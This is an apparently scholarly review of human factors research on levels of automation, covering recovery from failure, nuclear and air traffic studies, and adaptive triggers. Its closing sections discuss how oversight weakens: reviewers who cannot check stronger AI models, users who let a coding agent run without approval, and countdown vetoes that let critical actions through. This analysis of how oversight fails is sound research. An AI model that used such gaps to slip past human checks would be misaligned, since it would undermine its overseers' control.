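Endsley and Kiris's results had suggested that designers should choose an intermediate level of automation to get most of the benefit while keeping the person involved. Onnasch and her colleagues doubted this. If each step up in automation improves routine performance but worsens recovery, every gain has a drawback and no intermediate level is obviously best. They recommended instead that, where recovery from failure is a serious concern, people keep some part in selecting and carrying out actions.

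"Medium" is also a poor guide because its meaning depends on the scale. At the middle level of Endsley's 1987 scale, the system decides and the person consents, which is beyond the proposed boundary. At level 5 of the later ten-level scale, the person makes the choice.

But the ranks cannot establish that every step up in automation makes recovery worse. If recovery were equally good with manual work, an alarm and automatic diagnosis, and collapsed only when the software started choosing treatments, tau would be −3/√(6 × 3) = −0.71. Averaged with a few zeros from other experiments, that value would look the same as one produced by a gradual decline. If the boundary is real, automation harms recovery little before it and much more after it. A designer could then automate up to the boundary and stop, which is close to the advice that Onnasch and her colleagues were arguing against.

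A designer needs to know the size of both the gain and the loss. Suppose a more automatic pump saves a nurse 20 minutes a night and stops working one night in 500. Over 500 nights it saves her about 167 hours, in exchange for one slower recovery from a failure. The pump is well worth it if the patient is stable that night, but most people would say it was not if the delay kills him. A designer cannot tell from a tau of −0.34 how long the delay would be.

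### Two aids on either side of the boundary

A more recent experiment measured such a delay in seconds. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025), Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues compared two aids that fall on opposite sides of the proposed boundary. They had 204 students, 102 with each aid, control simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. The students accepted aircraft into their sector, handed them off to the next sector, and looked for pairs that would come within five nautical miles of each other at the same altitude.

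The lower-degree aid highlighted every pair of aircraft flying at the same altitude on converging paths. Some of these pairs would pass each other safely, so the student had to identify the real conflicts and tell one aircraft in each to climb. The higher-degree aid found the real conflicts and ordered the climb itself. Each aid dealt correctly with 24 of 30 conflicts and did nothing about the same six. The student got no warning of these six and had to notice them and act.

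| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of the missed conflicts that students resolved | no reliable difference (p = 0.14) |
| Time to resolve them | 12.1 seconds longer with the higher-degree aid (0.46 standard deviations) |
| Interventions against aircraft that were not in conflict | more with the lower-degree aid (0.63) |
| Trust in the aid | higher with the higher-degree aid (0.95) |
| Workload | slightly higher with the lower-degree aid, not reliably (p = 0.08) |
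| Engagement with the task | slightly higher with the lower-degree aid (p = 0.05) |
| Fatigue | no difference |
| Accepting and handing on aircraft | no difference |

An aircraft flying at 510 knots, a typical speed in the simulation, covers about 1.7 nautical miles during the 12.1-second delay. That is a third of the distance the students had to keep between aircraft, but the delay did not reliably increase the number of conflicts they missed.

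The result supports the part of the lumberjack effect that concerns recovery from failure. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure how well students detected conflicts while the aid worked, so the experiment cannot show whether the higher-degree aid improved routine performance enough to offset the delay. They also did not measure situation awareness, because the sessions were already long and the questions would have interrupted them.

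The delay may have causes other than lost awareness. Students with the lower-degree aid intervened against more aircraft that were in no danger. People who are quicker to intervene resolve real conflicts sooner but also raise more false alarms, so part of the 12-second delay may come from these students' greater readiness to act. They also had more practice, since they resolved the highlighted conflicts themselves throughout the session, while students with the other aid only had to act when it failed.

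Every three minutes the students also rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. When a student rated her workload one point above her own average, her odds of resolving the next missed conflict were lower by a factor of 1.75. One point more fatigue lowered the odds by a factor of 1.40, and one point more trust raised them by a factor of 1.36. These relationships did not differ reliably between the two aids.

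Students using the higher-degree aid recovered worse when they felt busier than usual, not when they felt idle. This fits poorly with a common explanation of the lumberjack effect, that highly automated work leaves people with too little to do and their attention drifts. In an earlier experiment with the same aid, Griffiths and colleagues had found no effect of workload, but students whose trust had risen were slower to recover. They could not reproduce the trust result in the later experiment, so none of these ratings is yet a reliable way for designers to predict who will recover badly.

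### Nuclear operators who showed no trade-off

The trade-off may not apply to professional operators, who have years of experience, work in crews and follow detailed procedures, whereas students learn a simulated job in an hour or two. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested this in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*.

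Eight crews of licensed operators each worked through a procedure four times, once manually and three times with a computer system that took over progressively more of it. They spent about half an hour opening and closing 16 pilot valves to test the system that relieves pressure in the reactor. One pilot valve, a different one each time, failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The crew was then supposed to close another valve that blocks the same line. Later, a disturbance elsewhere in the plant, followed by an automatic shutdown of the reactor, made the stuck valve a problem again.

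The degree of automation did not reliably affect the crews' response times, their performance with the fault or their workload. Their situation awareness scores rose with more automation, contrary to the prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning advised designers to be cautious about applying the lumberjack model to complex work.

Jamieson and Skraaning had already reviewed other nuclear simulator data in their slides *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. In a 2002 experiment, automated procedures made routine work more efficient (p = 0.014), while recovery, awareness and workload did not change. However, the reported statistics are consistent with only six participants, whom the slides describe both as licensed operators and as mostly engineers. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. Experts examined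 17 episodes in which operators had probably fallen out of the loop, but did not find the expected loss of performance.

Jamieson and Skraaning also tried to calculate the level of automation in six realistic scenarios from 1998, by counting how often and for how long controllers, protection systems and automatic programs were active, and how much the operators did by hand. Reasonable formulas gave different answers, and they could justify almost any classification. A single number may describe an aid built for an experiment better than a plant in which dozens of automatic devices switch on and off.

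### Objections to the nuclear experiment

Wickens, Onnasch and two co-authors replied in the same issue of the journal *Human Factors* with *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They argued that the study had tested the wrong kind of failure. The stuck valve was a fault in the plant, and the computer aid for the procedure was still available. A working aid might be expected to help people deal with a plant fault, and a more automated aid might help them more. A proper test would have made the aid itself disappear or suggest a wrong step.

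The distinction is clear on the ward. If the drip line leaks, the diagnosis software still works and may help the doctor find the leak, but if the software crashes, she has to work without it. The nuclear case was less clear. Because the valve had not closed, the conditions for the next step were not met, so the automated procedure could not continue and the crew lost its help.

Wickens and colleagues also pointed out that the experiment did not measure routine performance. It did not find the expected harm to recovery, but it also could not show whether the more automated procedures helped in normal conditions. This weakens the experiment as a test of the whole model, but not as a test of the prediction that people recover worse from failures when automation is higher.

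Their objection to the number of crews was more serious, because with eight crews a real difference could easily fail to reach significance. Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020), adding data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. The effects of automation on response time and task performance were still far from significant (p = 0.78 and p = 0.70), and they calculated a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they had assumed (power = 0.94). This answers the objection for effects of that size, but smaller effects could still exist.

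The two sides disagreed most about the awareness scores. After each scenario the operators rated how important certain readings had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. A good score may show general knowledge of the plant, which operators would have from years of training regardless of what the computer did. Jamieson and Skraaning found this criticism a little one-sided, since the meta-analysis had counted errors of omission and commission as evidence of poor awareness. They have a point about consistency, but it doesn't answer the objection to their own measure. The rise in awareness is therefore the weakest part of the case against the lumberjack effect, although it is the only result that directly contradicts the effect.

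The operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties and worse cooperation with the computer as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues thought these ratings deserved more weight because they were the most direct evidence on the question. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the model makes no prediction about how people feel, and that the operators may simply have disliked an unfamiliar system. Experienced operators often know when a system would leave them in trouble, so their ratings are a reason to keep looking for a loss of performance, but they cannot substitute for a measured loss.

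### Endsley's critique and the search for professional evidence

Endsley joined the dispute in 2024. Unlike Wickens, she accepted that a stuck valve was a fair example of how automation fails in practice, but she agreed with his other objections and added several. After the first stuck valve, the crews would have expected another in the later scenarios. Ratings made at the end may reflect what people had worked out by then, not what they knew when the valve failed. Operators following a checklist with no competing tasks are also less likely to lose track of the situation than people who divide their attention. The displays may also have been good enough to prevent this problem.

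Jamieson and Skraaning rejected most of this. They had randomised the order of the conditions for each crew. Although the fault kept coming back, some crews never found the solution and others found it but failed to apply it in time, which suggests that they had not learned to expect it. The crews also had competing tasks, because they had to diagnose several accumulating problems at once.

Endsley argued more broadly that the lumberjack effect is a matter of probability. More automation makes people more likely to miss failures, even though they often notice them, so a few experiments without the effect do not refute it. She cited Gawron's review of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents, 58% of which she classed as problems of awareness or being out of the loop. These cases show that trained professionals do lose track of automated systems, but they cannot show that higher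 automation makes this more likely, because they include only flights on which something went wrong and leave out the accidents that automation prevented.

She also reread the other experiments that Jamieson and Skraaning had used as evidence against the effect. Calhoun's had six participants, one by Cummings and Mitchell had three at each level, and one by Metzger and Parasuraman had 20 experienced air traffic controllers. In all three she saw trends in the predicted direction, with p-values of 0.16, 0.07 and 0.14. These trends only weakly support the effect, but experiments this small are equally weak evidence that it is absent.

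Jamieson and Skraaning listed six experiments in realistic settings, including two of their own. Only three measured recovery after a failure, and the degree of automation made no reliable difference in any of them. They listed another of the six, Sarter and Schroeder's icing study, only as a case where automation helped, although its pilots' performance dropped more after a wrong command than after a wrong status report. They left out this disadvantage of higher automation, found with professionals in a realistic simulator, because the pilots never had to take over from a system that had stopped.

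Shayne Loft, who co-authored the 2025 air traffic experiment, suggested in 2024 that researchers reanalyse the studies of professionals with Bayesian statistics. A non-significant result from an ordinary test does not distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 10 in favour of "no effect" means that the data are ten times as probable under the hypothesis that automation makes no difference as under the stated alternative. Jamieson and Skraaning worried that the result would depend on subjective choices about that alternative. The concern is fair, but researchers can report the factor for several alternatives and show how much it changes.

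### What counts as a failure

The argument about the valve raised the question of what counts as automation failure. Skraaning and Jamieson opened the 2024 exchange with *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, which argued that researchers had defined failure either too narrowly, as the sudden loss of an automatic function, or too broadly, as anything unexpected that automation does. Experiments that use the narrow definition miss most of what goes wrong in practice, while the broad one allows almost any bad outcome to count as support for a theory.

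They sorted failures by how they come about. On the ward, their categories might look like this:

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | Part of the automation itself breaks | The pump loses power and stops |
| Systemic failure | The automation works, but something it depends on misleads it | A sensor slips and reads too low, so the pump gives too much of the drug |
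| Interaction breakdown | The design hides from people what the automation is doing | The pump switches from holding a target pressure to a fixed rate, with only a small symbol to show it |
| Human or organisational slip | People use it wrongly, often through poor training or design | A nurse who has never used this model turns off the automatic control by accident |

The 2009 crash of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 near Amsterdam has been cited as a case of systemic failure. A faulty altimeter indicated that the aircraft was almost on the ground, so the automatic throttle reduced the engines to idle, as it should for a landing. The aircraft was still in the air, and it lost speed until it stalled. The throttle had worked as designed, so an investigator who checked only that would have found no fault.

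Nearly all of the nine experiments behind the average of −0.34 concern one category of failure, in which the person takes over a job that the machine has dropped, as when the pump loses power. The slipped sensor is harder to deal with because the pump keeps running, its display looks normal, and the nurse first has to realise that anything is wrong. A higher degree of automation could well do more harm here, because she has fewer reasons to look at the patient, but we can't tell how much more from experiments on complete breakdowns.

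Kanaan and Donmez reviewed driving studies and found that 82 used situations where the car's automation enters an unexpected or hidden mode, while only two used a systemic failure. They suggested that researchers may choose familiar failures because they are convenient, or because realistic ones take more time and money to build.

Other contributors wanted to set different boundaries for what counts as an automation failure. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, proposed a complementary classification based on whether a task calls for skill, rules or knowledge. They argued that operators regard any loss of support or wrong behaviour as a failure, whatever its technical cause. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wanted to study how a whole system of several people and machines responds to failures.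 Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, pointed out that the concept of automation failure becomes harder to apply as the boundaries of the system widen. For example, if a hospital's staffing policy is part of the system, a tired nurse's mistake can count as an automation failure.

Mumaw (2024) argues in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* that the main task of human factors is to specify how the interface shows people what the automation is doing, both when it breaks and when it "performs as designed" and still causes an accident. His view fits the case of the slipped sensor, because a nurse who can see that the pump has raised the dose four times in an hour can suspect the reading without knowing what has broken. Jamieson and Skraaning considered this view too narrow because designers need to know which failures people find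 hard to notice before they can decide what to display.

Endsley's most useful objection was that nobody had shown people respond differently to the different categories of failure. If a nurse were equally slow to notice a dead pump and a slipped sensor, the distinction would matter to engineers but would not help predict human performance. Skraaning and Jamieson accepted that the evidence was missing and said they were studying how nuclear operators respond to systemic failures.

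Automation also tends to fail more often in experiments than in real work. In the 2025 air traffic study, the aid missed one conflict in five, so students soon learned that it needed watching. Loft noted that people often miss the first failure and detect later ones better, and that only a handful of studies have tested a single, rare failure. Averaging over repeated failures may therefore hide the effect of the first, which matters most on a ward where the pump has worked for three years.

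Another difference could help the operators. Experimenters usually make an aid fail at random, so participants can learn only how often it fails. Loft observed that in aviation and defence, reliability depends on the circumstances, and experienced operators learn when to expect trouble. A nurse might learn that the pump's readings become unreliable whenever the patient turns over. She could then let it run for most of the night and check it at those moments.

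## Choosing a level and changing it during the work

A nurse who lets a drug pump run and checks it whenever the patient turns over changes how much she relies on it during the night. The pump's designer has to decide beforehand how much it should do and whether that should change. In the 2000 article that introduced their four stages, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed a procedure for choosing a level.

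### Testing a level against what it does to people

The designer first decides which stages to automate and gives each one a provisional level. On the ward, this might mean fully automatic measurement, automatic diagnosis, a recommended dose, and a pump that starts only after the doctor consents. She then examines how this design affects the staff's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill. If the doctors stop looking at the blood tests, for example, she lowers the diagnosis level and checks the effects again.

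After a design passes these tests, the designer considers how reliable the automation is and what its errors would cost. *Designing automation for human use* (Parasuraman, 2000) adds how easily the system can be integrated with others. If the system is reliable, gathering and analysing information can be highly automated. For choosing an action, the recommended level of automation depends on risk, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens define as the cost of an error multiplied by its probability. The system can choose when the risk is low, but when it is high they recommend a low level, at which the computer offers suggestions and the person decides, partly because a person who may have to take over needs to be familiar with the situation. They make an exception when a person has no time to respond, as with an airbag.

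This procedure is a less objective basis for design than Parasuraman claims, because the designer must still judge how much awareness to give up for a given saving in effort. A pump that halves the nurse's workload, for example, may also leave her less aware of the patient. Experiments on similar jobs can't always predict the effects either, since Kaber and Endsley's game and their robot task gave opposite results on awareness. The designer therefore has to test her own system with the people who will use it. Parasuraman also wanted researchers to combine such judgements with quantitative models.

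### Comparing gains and losses

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) provides a model for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Its inputs are the probability of a failure, how often the person and the machine each miss a failure or raise a false alarm, and how good or bad the results of right and wrong decisions would be.

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a nurse or an alarm should watch for internal bleeding. Let p be the share of patients who bleed, and let M be the value of catching a bleed instead of missing it. F is the value of avoiding a false alarm. The alarm is the better choice if

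p × (nurse's miss rate − alarm's miss rate) × M + (1 − p) × (nurse's false-alarm rate − alarm's false-alarm rate) × F > 0.

The nurse might miss 20% of bleeds and wrongly suspect bleeding in 2% of healthy patients, while the alarm misses 5% of bleeds and goes off for 10% of healthy patients. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm (M = 100, F = 1) and 1% of patients bleed, the sum is 0.15 − 0.08 = 0.07, so the hospital should use the alarm. If only 0.5% of patients bleed, the sum is slightly below zero and the nurse is the better choice, even though the error rates are the same.

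A simpler version of this reasoning compares two levels of automation. Suppose the higher level gains B in each routine case and loses C more than the lower level in each failure. If a share p of cases are failures, the average gain is (1 − p)B − pC, which is positive only while

p < B/(B + C).

If an automatic pump saves two minutes per dose change when it works and adds 98 minutes when it fails, it saves time on average only if its failure rate is below 2/(2 + 98) = 2%. At a failure rate of 1% it saves one minute per dose change on average, and at 3% it adds one.

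The limit falls quickly as failures become more serious. A hospital can't express a patient's death in minutes without putting a value on a life, but the table shows how the limit changes as that value rises. It also shows how much evidence the hospital would need. After n cases without a failure, one can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

| Extra loss per failure (C), with B = 2 | Failure rate must be below | Failure-free cases needed to show this |
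|---|---|---|
| 98 | 2% | 150 |
| 9,998 | 0.02% | 15,000 |
| 999,998 | 0.0002% | 1,500,000 |

A pump that changes the dose 20 times a night would provide the 150 cases in about a week, the 15,000 in about two years and the 1.5 million in over 200 years. A thousand pumps could provide the 1.5 million in 75 nights, but only if the patients were similar enough for one ward's experience to apply to another. For rare catastrophes, the designer will therefore usually have to decide without knowing whether the failure rate is below the limit.

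When the rate is uncertain, she should use the average of the rates she thinks possible, weighted by their probability, rather than the most likely rate. Suppose she is 90% sure that the pump fails in 0.1% of cases, but sees a 10% chance that her patients differ so much from those in the trials that it fails in 30%. The average is 3.1%, which is above the 2% limit, even though the most likely rate is far below it. She could settle the question quickly by having doctors approve each dose at first. If the software gets ten in a row right, the 30% rate becomes very unlikely and the average falls to about 0.2%.

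This approach assumes that the rate stays the same after the trial. Tan et al. discuss automation that becomes less reliable without any indication, so people have to infer the change from a few scattered errors while they work. A hospital that raises the pump's automation level after a good month would need to keep checking a sample of the doses it gives.

Expected value is not the only reasonable criterion for choosing a level, and Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss others. A hospital might refuse any design in which one undetected error can kill, however small the average loss, and accept less benefit on ordinary nights to avoid that risk.

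### What can trigger a change of level

The best level of automation can change during a shift. A nurse may be able to work out doses herself at midnight but be too busy at two o'clock. Adaptive automation changes the level during the work in response to the situation or the person's state. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* notes that designers usually want to prevent workload from becoming too high or too low. The difficulty is finding a signal that shows when either is happening.

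| Trigger | Example on the ward | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An event | The pump calls the nurse and holds its rate when a sensor reading jumps | Designers have to foresee the event |
| Performance | The pump starts choosing doses when the nurse answers alarms late | The change comes after her work has already suffered |
| Physiology | The pump starts choosing doses when her heart rate or brain activity suggests overload | The signals are noisy and differ between people |
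| Self-report | The pump adjusts after she rates her own workload | The question interrupts her, and she may misjudge her state |

Prinzel (1998), in *A Psychophysiological Assessment of the Efficacy of Event-Related Potentials and Electroencephalogram*, tested a physiological trigger for switching between manual and automatic control. Thirty-six people did a tracking task, and in one group each person's own brain waves determined the switches. There was also a control group and a "yoked" group, in which each person got the same switches as a partner in the first group. Both partners did the same amount of manual work, but the switches matched only the first partner's state. Without the yoked group, an experimenter could mistake the benefit of regular breaks for the benefit of well-timed ones. In a 2003 article on the same method, Prinzel and colleagues reported better tracking and lower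 workload when people's own brain activity controlled the switching.

A performance trigger can go wrong in a less obvious way. In *Measurement of Situation Awareness Effects of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Control* (Perry, Segall and Kaber, 2005), eight people guided simulated aircraft to two airports while also watching a gauge. An aid for the air traffic task came on when they missed too many of the gauge's movements and went off when they watched the gauge well again. Depending on the trial, the aid gathered information about each aircraft, listed the aircraft in conflict, recommended how to resolve conflicts, or took over aircraft close to the airport.

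People monitored the gauge less well when the aid listed conflicts or recommended solutions, probably because these aids gave them more to read. The aid that recommended solutions also stayed on longer than the others, possibly because it added to the workload that had triggered it. A designer can check for this by testing whether the aid improves the signal that switches it on.

Griffiths and colleagues found that ratings of workload, fatigue and trust predict recovery, which suggests that self-reports could also trigger a change in the level of automation, though not yet reliably.

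In *Teaming With Technology*, Jessica Johnson (2025) combined 35 studies that compared adaptive automation with fixed automation or manual work. She found improvements of roughly 0.35 standard deviations in task performance, 0.30 in safety measures and 0.50 in workload. Triggers based on the person's state gave the largest gains, while those based on performance gave the smallest and least consistent. She cites experiments by Jürgen Sauer and colleagues in which performance triggers sometimes made people more tired and anxious. Operators may well feel watched when they know the machine will step in after a mistake.

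Her figures are rough. The confidence intervals for the three effects all have exactly the same width, which would be unlikely for measures that come from different sets of studies. The result is also hard to use because she compares adaptive automation with a mixture of fixed automation and manual work, so part of the gain may come from having any automation at all.

### Mixing automation with periods of manual work

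A system can also change levels on a schedule. Regular periods of manual work are meant to keep people informed and in practice, with automation giving them a rest in between. Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, tested how such a schedule interacts with the level of automation.

Kaber and Endsley had participants control a changing process while monitoring a gauge. Low, intermediate or high automation took over the main task for 20, 40 or 60% of the time, and participants did it by hand for the rest. They compared these combinations with fully manual and fully automatic control. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, a thesis that appears to describe the same experiment, reports thirty participants and names the five levels as batch processing, shared control, blended decision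 making, supervisory control and full automation.

The level and the schedule affected different things:

| Measure | What made the main difference |
|---|---|
| Performance on the main task | The level, with low automation best |
| Situation awareness | The level, with intermediate automation best |
| People's ratings of workload | The share of time under automation |
| Watching the gauge | The share of time under automation, with more automation better |

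The higher awareness at intermediate levels did not improve performance or reduce workload. Kaber and Endsley found the best performance at the low level, although Johnson cites their experiment as evidence that intermediate levels improved performance.

People performed best overall when automation ran the whole time, but batch processing, the best level, did better on a different schedule. A designer therefore has to test the level and schedule together instead of picking the best of each from separate experiments. The experiment had only thirty participants for many combinations, so the exact ranking of levels may not hold up elsewhere. The more general result, that the schedule mainly affects spare attention, is plausible because people who are not doing the main task can look at the gauge.

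### What goes wrong at handover

Each change of level takes some effort, because the person has to find out what the system has been doing and resume the work. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2013) argues that this effort makes alternating between manual and automatic control problematic as a long-term strategy.

Suppose the nurse needs 30 seconds to hand dosing to the pump and another 30 to take it back, and the pump saves her 10 seconds of work a minute. The pump has to run for six minutes before she gains anything, so a trigger that switches every two or three minutes would make her busier, although each switch might look sensible. Designers can reduce such switching by setting separate thresholds, so that the pump takes over at a workload of 8 out of 10 and returns control only when the workload has fallen to 5. Kaber and Endsley also suggest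 that automation should perhaps run for longer periods than earlier experiments had used.

Recovery also depends on what the automation was doing before it handed over. In the air traffic experiment by Perry and colleagues, people landed more aircraft safely during manual periods if the aid had been gathering or analysing information than if it had been recommending decisions or handling aircraft. Perry and colleagues suggest that people needed time to stop thinking in terms of the aid's recommendations and return to finding conflicts themselves. The experiment had only eight participants, too few to settle the matter, but the result agrees with other evidence that people recover more easily when they have been choosing the actions themselves.

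A handover is most dangerous when somebody misses it. If the pump stops choosing doses while the nurse is at another bed, she believes it is still choosing them when it needs her to take over. This mode confusion can also happen in the opposite direction, when a nurse adjusts the rate by hand and the pump changes it back. A message on the screen is not enough to prevent it. The pump could keep a safe rate and sound an alarm until someone at the bedside confirms that they have taken over, though a pump that has lost power cannot keep the infusion going until then.

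### Systems that adjust their own level

Recent research on adaptive systems aims to check, before deployment, whether they will intervene safely. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, give the example of a car that should intervene only to prevent a collision. A slight alert may be enough if the car detects an inattentive driver early, but it has to brake if the driver does not respond.

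Their method starts with a computer simulation of the driver's thinking, which runs in steps of 50 milliseconds. An algorithm uses the simulated driver's behavior in many situations to build a much simpler model, with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. A second program treats the drive as a game between the car and this simplified driver. It searches for a strategy the car can use to prevent a crash whatever the driver does within the model's rules. If it finds none, the designers can make the model more detailed or give the car more ways to intervene, and search again.

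A failed search shows designers, before they put anyone on the road, that the planned level of automation is too low or that the car needs better information about the driver. But the guarantee covers only drivers who behave like the driver model, and Hajnorouzi and colleagues have so far applied the method to one simplified driving scenario without real drivers. That test did not include refining the driver model after a failure.

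van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *Designing by Degree*, took a more practical approach to fleets of uncrewed naval boats. They showed two naval experts a version in which the operator chooses among the system's proposals and another in which the system pursues goals and the operator can intervene afterwards. The experts had no clear preference, and favoured different versions in different situations. The researchers then mixed the levels. The system gathers and interprets information largely on its own, and proposes actions in ranked order. Routine manoeuvres run automatically, while actions that affect safety or could escalate a conflict need human approval. Two more experts evaluated this version, which is enough to find problems in a design but not to show that it improves performance.

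Before a mission, the crew can configure which actions run automatically, and can lock critical ones so that nobody can switch them to automatic during the mission. The lock is a good protection against a tired operator who wants fewer messages. But "human-approved" execution, as described, allows the system to act either after explicit approval or when a visible countdown runs out. The countdown gives the operator only a veto, so an operator who is looking at another boat could let a critical action through. The lock would protect against inattention only if locked actions always required explicit approval. Van Tuijn and colleagues also list mode confusion as a disadvantage, since operators may lose track of which actions are in which mode.

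### The automation conundrum

In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley returned to the automation conundrum, her observation that people oversee a system less well as it becomes more reliable. The problem arises whichever level is chosen, and engineers who make a system more reliable also make its remaining failures harder to handle.

*A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018) presents figures for self-driving test cars in California to show how much the cars still had to improve, but the figures also illustrate the conundrum. In 2017, Mercedes-Benz's cars drove an average of 4.5 miles between disengagements, the moments when the automation stops driving, and Waymo's drove 5,596. At 30 miles an hour, that is one disengagement every nine minutes for Mercedes-Benz and one every 187 hours for Waymo. A driver who has to take over every nine minutes will probably keep her eyes on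 the road, but few people could stay ready to take over for 187 hours.

Despite the conundrum, the more reliable car may still be safer. In the pump example, with a failure rate of 1%, B = 2 and C = 98, the higher level saved one minute per dose change. If engineers cut the failure rate to 0.1%, the saving rises to 1.9 minutes, provided the nurse handles failures as well as before. If she watches less and C rises as a result, the saving shrinks, but it falls back to one minute only when C reaches about 1,000, ten times its old value. The net effect therefore depends on whether people's recovery gets worse faster than the failures get rarer, which experiments so far have not measured.

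The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) applies the same concern to people who review the work of current AI systems. It reports that experts with doctorates get about 65% right on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions, while the best model's score rose from 39% in late 2023 to roughly 94% in 2026. This is partly a different problem from Endsley's. A nurse who has lost track of her patient can catch up by reading the chart, but catching up doesn't help a reviewer who could not have answered the question himself. Changing the level of automation won't help him much either. He needs evidence that he can check, such as a calculation or a source.

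Endsley addresses the conundrum by designing for the person's awareness. The system should clearly show its current mode and limits, be easy to understand and predict, and support the person when control passes between them. She also treats the level of automation, adaptive automation and the granularity of control as choices that affect how engaged people stay. Granularity is how detailed the person's instructions are. A nurse could set every flow rate, program a sequence of rates, pick a ready-made plan for a patient who is bleeding, or enter a target blood pressure.

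For teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, Endsley recommends goal-level instructions because they are simple to give, but they conflict somewhat with keeping people engaged. A nurse who enters only a target pressure has no reason to think about the dose, which is how the pump masked the bleeding.

### Letting the person set the level

The person can also decide how much the system does. *What to Automate* (2013) calls this adaptable automation and gives the example of an autopilot that the pilot can adjust at any time. In adaptive automation, the system makes the change. Between the two, the system can propose a change of level and wait for consent, or announce one and allow a veto, as it can with each dose. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* (Clamann, 2003) treats who decides when to invoke automation as a separate design question.

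The person has some advantages in choosing the level. A nurse knows that two patients are about to arrive from surgery, while a trigger based on her heart rate responds only after they arrive. She is also unlikely to be surprised by a change she ordered. In Sauer's experiments, according to Johnson, people under high stress used more active strategies and felt more confident when they controlled the level than when the system did. Control might also protect skills, since a nurse could work by hand on quiet nights to stay in practice, but the evidence on this is thin. None of Johnson's 35 studies measured skills over the long term, and the two that tested manual performance afterwards had conflicting results.

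Choosing a level also takes time, and the nurse has the least time when she most needs help. People may also choose badly. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, who can set how much it does without asking, let it run without manual approval in more sessions as they gained experience. Some of them may have judged its reliability correctly, but someone who had just been lucky would develop the same habit. Letting people set the level therefore doesn't remove the conundrum, because a reliable system gives them a reason to raise the level.

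A hospital could combine the two approaches. The nurse would decide when the pump may choose ordinary doses, and the pump could offer to take over when it detects that she is busy. Doses above a fixed limit would always need a doctor's approval, with no countdown, and no one on the ward could change that rule during the night. The hospital would have to set the limit low enough to catch dangerous doses but high enough to keep requests rare, because the testers who answered fifty permission requests had almost stopped refusing dangerous requests.
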